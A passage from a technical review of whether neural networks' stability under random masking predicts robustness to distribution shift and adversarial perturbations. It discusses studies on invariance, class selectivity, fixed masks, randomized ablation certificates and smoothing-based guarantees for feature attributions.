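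$$r_{SA\cdot O}=\frac{r_{SA}-r_{SO}\,r_{OA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SO}^2)(1-r_{OA}^2)}}$$

Suppose a study reports a correlation of r_SA = 0.9 between stability (S) and accuracy under shift (A). If r_SO = 0.9 and r_OA = 0.95, where O is accuracy on the original distribution, the partial correlation between S and A controlling for O is only 0.33, and it would take about 70 networks to detect a correlation of that size reliably. If r_SO and r_OA are both 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.84. Readers can therefore tell little from r_SA alone about how much stability adds to original accuracy as a predictor.

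Deng and colleagues compared 150 ImageNet classifiers and found correlations above 0.9 between accuracy and invariance to rotation. The correlations were high on both ordinary and shifted images, so they could partly reflect some networks being better overall. Networks trained on more data tended to be both more accurate and more invariant. On the two hardest datasets, most of the networks trained only on ImageNet had similarly low accuracy, and networks trained on more data accounted for much of the trend.

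Their invariance score also measures more than stability. If p and p′ are the network's top probabilities for an image and its altered copy, then

$$\mathrm{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{p\,p'} & \text{if the predicted class is the same}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Deng and colleagues deliberately include confidence in their score. A network that gives the same answer twice with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9, while an equally stable one with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5. When they instead measured only the change in the probabilities, using the standard Jensen–Shannon divergence, the correlation with accuracy was strong on ordinary images (−0.86, where a smaller change goes with higher accuracy) but weak on three shifted datasets (between −0.30 and 0.13).

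Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, used a method closer to masking, since one of their alterations erases random patches of the image. They made ten altered copies of each test example and measured the share to which the network gave its most common answer. They evaluated over 3,000 networks on more than 100 pairs of training and test data, including tasks such as predicting star ratings for product reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. This score correlated strongly with accuracy after the shift and beat earlier measures in all but one comparison.

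The range of networks may explain some of this. To get enough variation in accuracy, Ng and colleagues trained some networks with random label errors, which also made those networks less smooth. Wrong labels could therefore lower both stability and accuracy without one causing the other. Ng and colleagues also computed the score on the shifted data, so people cannot use it to detect a problem before they have collected such data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists this kind of invariance as a promising predictor, but calls detecting generalisation failures a significant challenge.

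### Does anything improve on ordinary accuracy?

*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) addresses this question most directly. It studies "effective robustness", which is how far a network's accuracy after a shift exceeds what one would expect from its accuracy before the shift. Few networks have much of it. The main exceptions are versions of CLIP, which were trained on a huge collection of captioned images.

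They measured sensitivity with Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the recognisable structure, such as edges. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues moved the amplitudes of one ordinary image towards those of another in 100 steps, and recorded the step at which the network first changed its answer. A later step means a more stable answer. The table compares this measure with ordinary accuracy by the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that each explains:

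| Shifted dataset | CLIP: ordinary accuracy | CLIP: amplitude stability | Others: ordinary accuracy | Others: amplitude stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 94% | 95% | 100% | 67% |
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints and settings) | 48% | 88% | 97% | 67% |
| ImageNet-R | 31% | 75% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 52% | 89% | 61% | 83% |
| ImageNet-A | 42% | 85% | 18% | 15% |
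| Gaussian noise | 68% | 82% | 65% | 93% |

Among the CLIP networks, ordinary accuracy explains 31 percent of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, and amplitude stability explains 75 percent. Together they explain at least 75 percent in this sample, so stability adds at least 44 percentage points to what ordinary accuracy explains alone. This is good evidence that some kinds of stability, measured on ordinary images, can improve on predictions made from ordinary accuracy alone.

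But the 33 CLIP networks are not independent, because Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made them by blending the weights of three networks before and after fine-tuning, in different proportions. Almost any property that changes steadily as the proportions change could correlate with accuracy. The other 33 networks are more varied, and ordinary accuracy was a better predictor than stability for them on three of the six datasets.

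Some measures of sensitivity predicted accuracy poorly. The overall size of a network's gradient explained at most 4 percent of the variation in accuracy among the non-CLIP networks on the shifts in the table. Among small CIFAR-10 networks with many of their weights removed by a standard method, no measure explained more than 24 percent of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no single measure is consistently best.

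None of these studies measured stability under random masks on ordinary images and then tested whether it predicts accuracy under distribution shift better than ordinary accuracy does. The Fourier experiment would be easy to adapt by hiding more and more random patches and recording when the network's answer first changes. Ideally, the networks compared would have similar training, and the fill used for hidden patches would not favour some of them.

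### A stable network with uneven results

Shrivastava and colleagues studied a masked autoencoder whose representations were nearly constant over 100 random masks. After fine-tuning on labels, the model also handled blur well. Its accuracy fell from 89.8 percent under the mildest blur to 80.8 percent under the strongest, and the average cosine similarity between blurred and sharp versions of an image fell from 0.966 to 0.790.

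Under the strongest blur, the similarity was about 0.915 for images that the network classified correctly and 0.289 for those it got wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that stable representations and accuracy are closely linked. But some of that link is automatic. The classifier computes its answer from the representation, so if the network recognises a sharp image and misclassifies the blurred one, the representation must have changed. The comparison also needs the sharp original, which a user with only a blurred photograph does not have. And it concerns which images one network gets wrong, so it is evidence on the first question rather than this one.

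Within ImageNet-C, accuracy fell more steeply under noise than under weather effects, contrast changes or JPEG compression. The network did well on many ImageNet-C corruptions but poorly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stability under masking predicts robustness to shifts in general.

We don't know whether the masked autoencoder did better than a less stable network would have, because the robustness tests did not include a matched network with ordinary training. The blur experiment also used only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 50 images each. With 500 images, an accuracy of 80.8 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points from sampling alone. That is small enough for the general pattern to hold within these ten classes, but the classes may not be typical.

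### Missing sensors and weak signals

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, makes a cleaner comparison between robustness to two problems a network may face in use: losing some of its sensors, and receiving a signal that is weak compared with the noise. Kurosawa trained networks to detect events in eight-channel data from earthquake monitors, an optical fibre in a borehole and vibrating machinery.

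Kurosawa trained four network designs with sensor dropout, which switched off each channel with a probability of 20 percent during training. Three designs were standard, and the fourth, CEPHALON, was large and had many redundant internal components. He also trained CEPHALON without sensor dropout. The scores below give the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing would score 0.5. At −5 decibels, the noise has about three times the power of the signal.

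| Network | All sensors, no added noise | 4 of 8 sensors lost | 7 of 8 sensors lost | Noise at −5 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON without sensor dropout | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.603 |
| CEPHALON | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.899 |
| Transformer | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| Convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.502 |

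In CEPHALON, sensor dropout improved both tolerance of missing sensors and robustness to weak signals. The second improvement is surprising because training included no added noise. Kurosawa suggests that noise in some channels is less likely to cause errors in a network that cannot rely on any one channel.

Comparing designs gives a different result. The two convolutional networks tolerated missing sensors at least as well as CEPHALON did, but their accuracy was close to chance under heavy noise. With seven sensors missing, the four designs rank in exactly the reverse of their order under noise. Four designs are too few to show that the two properties generally conflict, but a user who had chosen a network for its tolerance of missing sensors would have chosen the worst one for noise. Ordinary accuracy would not have helped the user choose, since it was nearly perfect for all four.

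Kurosawa concludes that the training method matters more than redundant components. Switching off most of CEPHALON's redundant components lowered its score under noise only from 0.899 to 0.853, while training without sensor dropout lowered it to 0.603. This supports the conclusion for CEPHALON. But the convolutional networks had the same training and failed, so something else in CEPHALON's design must matter too. Kurosawa also suggests that simple detectors can gain much of this robustness from sensor dropout. The results do not show this for noise, because he did not train the simple detectors without sensor dropout.

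In an experiment with a much larger shift, Kurosawa trained on the earthquake and machinery data and tested on the borehole data, and the score was 0.241. This is well below 0.5, so the network usually ranked non-events above events, although Kurosawa describes the result as chance. Five labelled borehole examples of each class were enough to raise the score to 0.93.

### Ranking features within a network

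If stable features are robust, removing the unstable ones should help a network after a distribution shift, or at least do little harm. Schoots and Cope (2023) ran this kind of experiment in *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, but ranked features by entropy instead of stability.

They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. The first network compressed an image into a string of 64 to 512 bits, and the second used the string to pick out the image from a small group. For a bit that is on for a share p of the images, the entropy is

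$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A bit that is on for half of the images has an entropy of 1, and one that is on for 1 percent has an entropy of 0.08. Schoots and Cope expected the low-entropy bits to be less reliable on new data. For example, a network that has seen a rare tree in one photograph may have learned that pattern of pixels rather than what such trees look like in general.

After training, they masked 15 to 25 percent of the bits by setting them to 0.5, a value between on and off. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for 51 pairs of networks:

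| Bits masked | CIFAR-10 | Tissue images | Handwritten digits | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 | −2.0 | +9.4 | +3.0 |
| Random | +2.5 | +3.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 | −7.8 | −16.6 | −18.5 |

Masking the lowest-entropy bits did far less harm than masking the highest-entropy ones, and it helped considerably on the digits. But averaged over the three shifted datasets, masking low-entropy bits raised accuracy by 3.5 points and masking random bits raised it by 3.2, so the evidence that low-entropy bits in particular do harm comes mostly from the digits. The results also varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 11 to 24 points for these two kinds of mask on the shifted data. Schoots and Cope found a clearer benefit in networks trained on smaller groups of images, even after allowing for ordinary accuracy. They could not explain why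 masking also helped on CIFAR-10 itself.

Low-entropy bits are a problem for any ranking of features by stability. A bit that is on for 1 percent of images has the same value in two unrelated images 98 percent of the time, so it would probably look very stable under masking. If such bits are the unreliable ones, a simple stability score would rank the worst features near the top. One remedy is to compare each bit's stability under masking with its agreement between different images, as with the cosine similarity of whole representations.

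Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, ranked units by stability under image corruptions such as noise and fog rather than under masks. They measured how much each channel in the first stage of a ResNet-18 changed relative to the change in the image. They then kept either the more stable or the less stable half of the channels, set the rest to zero and retrained a linear classifier on clean images. Across 15 kinds of corruption, accuracy fell less between clean and corrupted images with the more stable half than with the less stable half.

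This is the most direct evidence that a network's more stable units are also its more robust ones, but it is limited because the channels for a given corruption were chosen by their stability under that same corruption. A ranking based on random masks would have to predict robustness to changes that were not used to produce it. A smaller fall in accuracy can also come from a lower starting point. A network that drops from 60 to 50 percent falls less than one that drops from 75 to 60, but it is less accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

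They also built a training method that repeatedly selects stable channels and replaces the others with altered copies of them. For a ResNet-50, this lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 75.7 to 74.5 percent. Better ordinary accuracy therefore cannot explain the improvement. The copying may account for part of it, since the method changes the variety of the channels as well as their stability.

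## Does stability under random masks protect against chosen perturbations?

The damage from the corruptions, lost sensors and new environments in those tests is mostly accidental. But an adversary searches for the most damaging change, which random masks are unlikely to include.

A classifier might recognise a brand from a logo in one of an image's 100 patches. If a researcher hides ten patches at random, the logo stays visible 90 percent of the time, so the classifier looks fairly stable. But an adversary can fool it every time by hiding only the logo.

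Extra copies of a feature help much more against random masks than against chosen ones. Suppose the logo appears in five patches and any one of them is enough. A mask that hides each patch independently with a probability of one half removes all five logos only about 3 percent of the time, but an adversary can remove them all by hiding just those five patches. Each further copy halves the random failure rate, while the adversary has to hide only one more patch.

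Sampling more masks does not solve this. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to hide ten patches out of 100, so a single combination that causes failure has almost no effect on the average. Statistical bounds on random changes have the same limitation. For example, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, estimate an error level that a network stays below in 95 percent of runs with random noise. An adversary can still choose noise from the other 5 percent.

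Adversaries can also alter parts of the input instead of hiding them, and how much redundancy helps then depends on what they can alter. Suppose that 100 inputs all equal the label, +1 or −1. One classifier reads a single input, and another averages all of them. The table shows how far each kind of change moves the output, using the standard deviation for random changes:

| Change to the input | Reads one input | Averages all 100 |
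|---|---|---|
| Random masks that hide half, with the usual division by q | 1 | 0.1 |
| Random noise of size 0.1 in every input | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chosen change of 0.1 in every input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reversal of the most damaging single input | 2 | 0.02 |

Averaging makes the output ten times as stable under masks and noise, and a hundred times as stable when an adversary reverses one input, but it doesn't protect against a small chosen change to every input. Spreading the evidence across more inputs can even make the output more vulnerable to such a change if the added inputs carry only faint signals. For example, if some inputs carry the label only as ±0.05 beneath a lot of noise, an adversary can reverse the signal in all of them by changing each one by 0.1.

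### Class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found a similar trade-off in trained networks. They controlled class selectivity, which is how far a unit responds to one class only:

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for the other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all. With 200 classes, a unit that responds equally to half of them and not at all to the rest scores 0.34.

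The training loss was the usual loss minus α times the network's average selectivity, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them.

Penalising selectivity made networks more robust to ordinary corruptions such as noise and changes in contrast. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5 percent with no penalty to 17 percent at α = −2. This is a sizeable relative gain, although the network still misclassified most of the corrupted images. Accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption with the ResNet-18, for 14 of 15 with a ResNet-50, and for 14 of 19 with a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10. Dividing each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones gave similar results, so the gain does not come simply from better ordinary accuracy.

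Worst-case perturbations had the opposite effect. Leavitt and Morcos used the gradient to find small changes to each pixel that would raise the network's error, either in a single step or in many small ones. The more selective networks were more robust as the attacks became stronger, although differences in ordinary accuracy obscured this pattern for the weakest attacks. Selectivity made no difference on the unaltered photographs of ImageNet-A.

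Leavitt and Morcos explain the trade-off by dimensionality, measured as the number of principal components needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in a layer. Less selective networks had more dimensions in their early layers. When they subtracted the representations of perturbed images from those of clean ones, the differences also had more dimensions in these networks, and far more for worst-case perturbations than for ordinary corruptions. Units in less selective networks were more consistently sensitive to changes in the image. They conclude that distributed representations give an adversary a larger "attack surface".

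This is plausible, but they did not change dimensionality separately from selectivity, so the extra dimensions could be a side effect. A more direct reason is that the less selective networks had larger gradients from input to output, so the same small change to the input could change the output more. These networks were more accurate on corrupted images even though they were less stable under small changes, which is a problem for using stability as a proxy for robustness.

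The many-step attack may also have been weaker than it sounds. It allowed a total change of up to 0.063 per pixel, but each step changed a pixel by only 0.0001, so the 40 steps used in the dimensionality analysis could change a pixel by at most 0.004.

### Why redundancy and selectivity can rise together

Leavitt and Morcos also found that adversarial training makes units more selective. This seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' finding, in their work on diffused redundancy, that adversarially trained networks have more redundancy. One might expect networks with more redundant units to have more distributed representations and less selective units.

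Ten units that all respond only to cats are both highly selective and highly redundant, because selectivity describes what each unit responds to and redundancy describes how much the units overlap.

Low dimensionality could produce both results. If the 2,048 units of a layer vary along only 50 independent directions, a random 205 units will usually still cover all 50, so dropping the rest loses little. An adversary would also have fewer directions in which to push the representation. Studies that Leavitt and Morcos cite found that adversarial training lowers the dimensionality of representations. The two sets of experiments also differ in the layers involved, since Nanda and colleagues studied the second-to-last layer, whereas the link between selectivity and dimensionality was clearest in early layers.

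### Networks built with a fixed mask

Masks can also be part of a network's design. In *RANDOM MASK*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) removed random positions from the feature maps of a network's early layers before training. Unlike in dropout, the mask stays the same during training and use.

The results looked very good against an adversary who has no access to the network and must prepare altered images on a different one. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with 85 percent of the positions removed withstood 90.3 percent of these attacks, compared with 7.6 percent for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 86.0 percent for an adversarially trained network. The masked network's accuracy on clean images was 90.1 percent, down from 95.3 percent for the ordinary network.

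It was a different matter when the adversary could use the network's own gradients. The attack size in this table is the largest change to a pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255:

| | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 50% of positions removed | 70% of positions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95.3% | 93.4% | 91.8% |
| Attacks of size 2 withstood | 24.3% | 42.4% | 49.3% |
| Attacks of size 4 withstood | 3.4% | 9.1% | 19.9% |
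| Attacks of size 8 withstood | 0.02% | 0.4% | 3.3% |

The mask gives real protection against the smallest attacks but almost none at size 8, the size used in the test without access. That test used a network with more positions removed, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable.

Much of the apparent robustness in the first results seems to come from a mismatch between the network under attack and the network used to prepare the attacks. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues attacked a network with 70 percent of its positions removed, using images prepared on other networks. It withstood 49 percent of the attacks prepared on an ordinary network, but only 23 percent of those prepared on another network with the same share of positions removed.

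The protection that remains probably doesn't come mainly from redundancy, because removing whole channels helped much less than removing scattered positions. With 90 percent of channels removed, the network withstood 19 percent of attacks of one type, compared with 83 percent when 90 percent of positions were removed. Luo and colleagues think that scattered gaps make a network rely more on how features are arranged. In support of this, their masked network was 64 percent accurate on images cut into 16 pieces and shuffled, compared with 83 percent for an ordinary network.

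### A guarantee from voting over masks

Random masks can give a guarantee against chosen perturbations if the system uses them to compute its answer. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) trained a network on images with most of the pixels hidden. To classify a new image, they ran the network on many randomly masked copies and took the most common answer.

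Suppose an image has n parts, each mask keeps exactly k of them, and an adversary alters r parts in any way. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ equally likely masks, and $\binom{n-r}{k}$ of them keep none of the altered parts. The chance that a mask keeps at least one altered part is therefore

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=1-\prod_{i=0}^{r-1}\frac{n-k-i}{n-i}$$

On every other mask, the network receives the same input as before the attack and gives the same answer. The adversary can therefore change at most a share Δ of the votes, whichever parts they alter and whatever they put there. A class that had more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes still has a majority after the attack.

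With n = 100, k = 10 and r = 2,

$$\Delta=1-\frac{90}{100}\cdot\frac{89}{99}\approx0.19$$

so an adversary who alters two parts cannot overturn a class that wins more than 69 percent of the masks. For six altered parts the class needs about 98 percent, and for seven even a unanimous vote is not enough.

The vote share is a kind of masking-stability score, so high stability does protect against an adversary here, but only if each mask hides most of the input. If each mask keeps half of the parts, altering a single part can affect half of the votes, and no vote share is high enough to guarantee the answer. The common test that hides half of an image therefore gives no such guarantee, even if the answer never changes.

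The guarantee covers the vote but not a single run of the original network on the whole image, where the altered parts are always visible. Researchers who want the guarantee therefore have to use the vote, even though it is less accurate and takes more computing time. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 masked copies for each prediction. This sampling adds a small chance of error, which they limited to 5 percent.

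The next table compares the accuracy of the vote with that of ordinary networks. The last column gives the number of pixels an adversary can change in any way while at least half of the test images are still certain, apart from that sampling error, to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of the vote | Altered pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
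| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

Masking lowers accuracy slightly on digits but by about 15 points on photographs. Keeping more pixels makes the vote more accurate but weakens the guarantee. On the digits, keeping 100 pixels instead of 45 raised accuracy to 98.8 percent but reduced the number of altered pixels the guarantee covers from eight to four.

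Actual robustness may be well above the guarantee. Levine and Feizi's attack on the digit classifier had to alter 31 pixels in a typical image, compared with nine for an ordinary network. A better attack might need fewer than 31, but it would still need more than the number the guarantee covers.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the adversary alters more pixels. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), the same method could guarantee the correct answer against 25 altered pixels for at most 7.6 percent of digits and 13.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images. The method gives no guarantee when an adversary slightly alters every pixel, as in the attacks that Leavitt and Morcos used, because every mask keeps some altered pixels. For the same reason, it gives no guarantee against a change of style that removes the coat from every patch of the leopard.

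### Limiting the effect of one part

A similar argument applies to explanations of a network's answers. An explanation might consist of the quarter of an image's patches that mattered most. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give an example in which a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from such a selection but answered "axolotl" when they revealed one more patch. They wanted to guarantee that this could not happen.

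Their method, multiplicative smoothing, averages the network's class probabilities over random masks that keep each patch with probability λ. Restoring or removing one patch changes what the network receives only under masks that would keep that patch, which is a share λ of them. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, the average can change by at most λ. Each restored or removed patch can therefore lower the top class by at most λ and raise the runner-up by at most λ. If the gap between them is p₁ − p₂, the answer cannot change until the number of such patches reaches

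$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}$$

For example, with a gap of 0.8 and λ = 1/8, r is 3.2, so the answer is safe for any three patches. The gap cannot exceed 1, so λ must be at most 1/2 to cover even one patch. This is the same limit as in the vote, where masks that keep half of the parts give no guarantee.

The bound does not require the masks to hide each patch independently, so Xue and colleagues could design a set of 64 masks and compute the average over them exactly. This removes the sampling error and needs far fewer runs than Levine and Feizi's 10,000. As with the vote, the guarantee applies to the average and not to the network on its own.

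Xue and colleagues also searched directly for damaging patches. They often found none until about half of the image had changed, so the guarantee is probably very conservative, although a search can miss the worst combination of patches. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, especially for ResNet-50 and less so for a vision transformer and RoBERTa.

### Estimating stability by sampling

Heavy smoothing can reduce accuracy too much to be practical. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid heavy smoothing by measuring how often the network's answer stays the same instead of whether it always does. They start from an explanation, reveal up to r more patches at random and check whether the network gives the same answer. The stability rate, τ, is the share of all such additions that leave the answer unchanged.

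The required number of samples follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If τ̂ is the share of N independent samples in which the answer survives, then

$$\Pr\big[|\hat\tau-\tau|\ge\varepsilon\big]\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An error of at most 0.1 with 90 percent confidence (ε = δ = 0.1) requires about N = 150 samples. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 15,000. The number of samples does not depend on image size or network type. The result applies to the original network, without a vote or average.

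However, this guarantee applies only to the average over random additions. Suppose an image has 196 patches, the explanation contains 49 of them, and revealing one particular patch always changes the answer. If r is 3, only about 2 percent of the random additions include that patch. The stability rate is about 98 percent, even though an adversary could change the answer every time by revealing that patch.

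Jin and colleagues also describe a test for "hard" stability, which means that no addition of up to r patches changes the answer. If the answer survives in every one of N samples, where

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

then one can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that at most a share ε of additions would change it. With ε and δ both at 0.1, 22 samples are enough. But this does not establish hard stability, because it allows up to 10 percent of additions to change the answer. In the example with one damaging patch, all 22 samples would miss it about 64 percent of the time.

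The stability rate is still useful for comparing explanations. For image classifiers, explanations based on gradients were less stable than those from LIME or from SHAP, which estimates each part's average contribution across many combinations of parts. The differences between methods were less clear on RoBERTa.

Light smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, also tended to raise the stability rate, most clearly for ResNets. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing raises a lower bound on the rate, multiplying the bound's distance from 1 by λ. As with noise stability, this happens because random masks most strongly weaken the terms that combine many inputs. The comparison holds the output's distance from the decision boundary fixed, but smoothing can also shrink that distance, which would cancel some of the benefit.

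Smoothing reduced accuracy modestly at λ = 0.5 and much more at λ = 0.25, where the guarantee from multiplicative smoothing can cover at most two of the 196 patches. Accuracy fell more gradually for transformers than for ResNets, a difference Jin and colleagues attribute to random masking during training.
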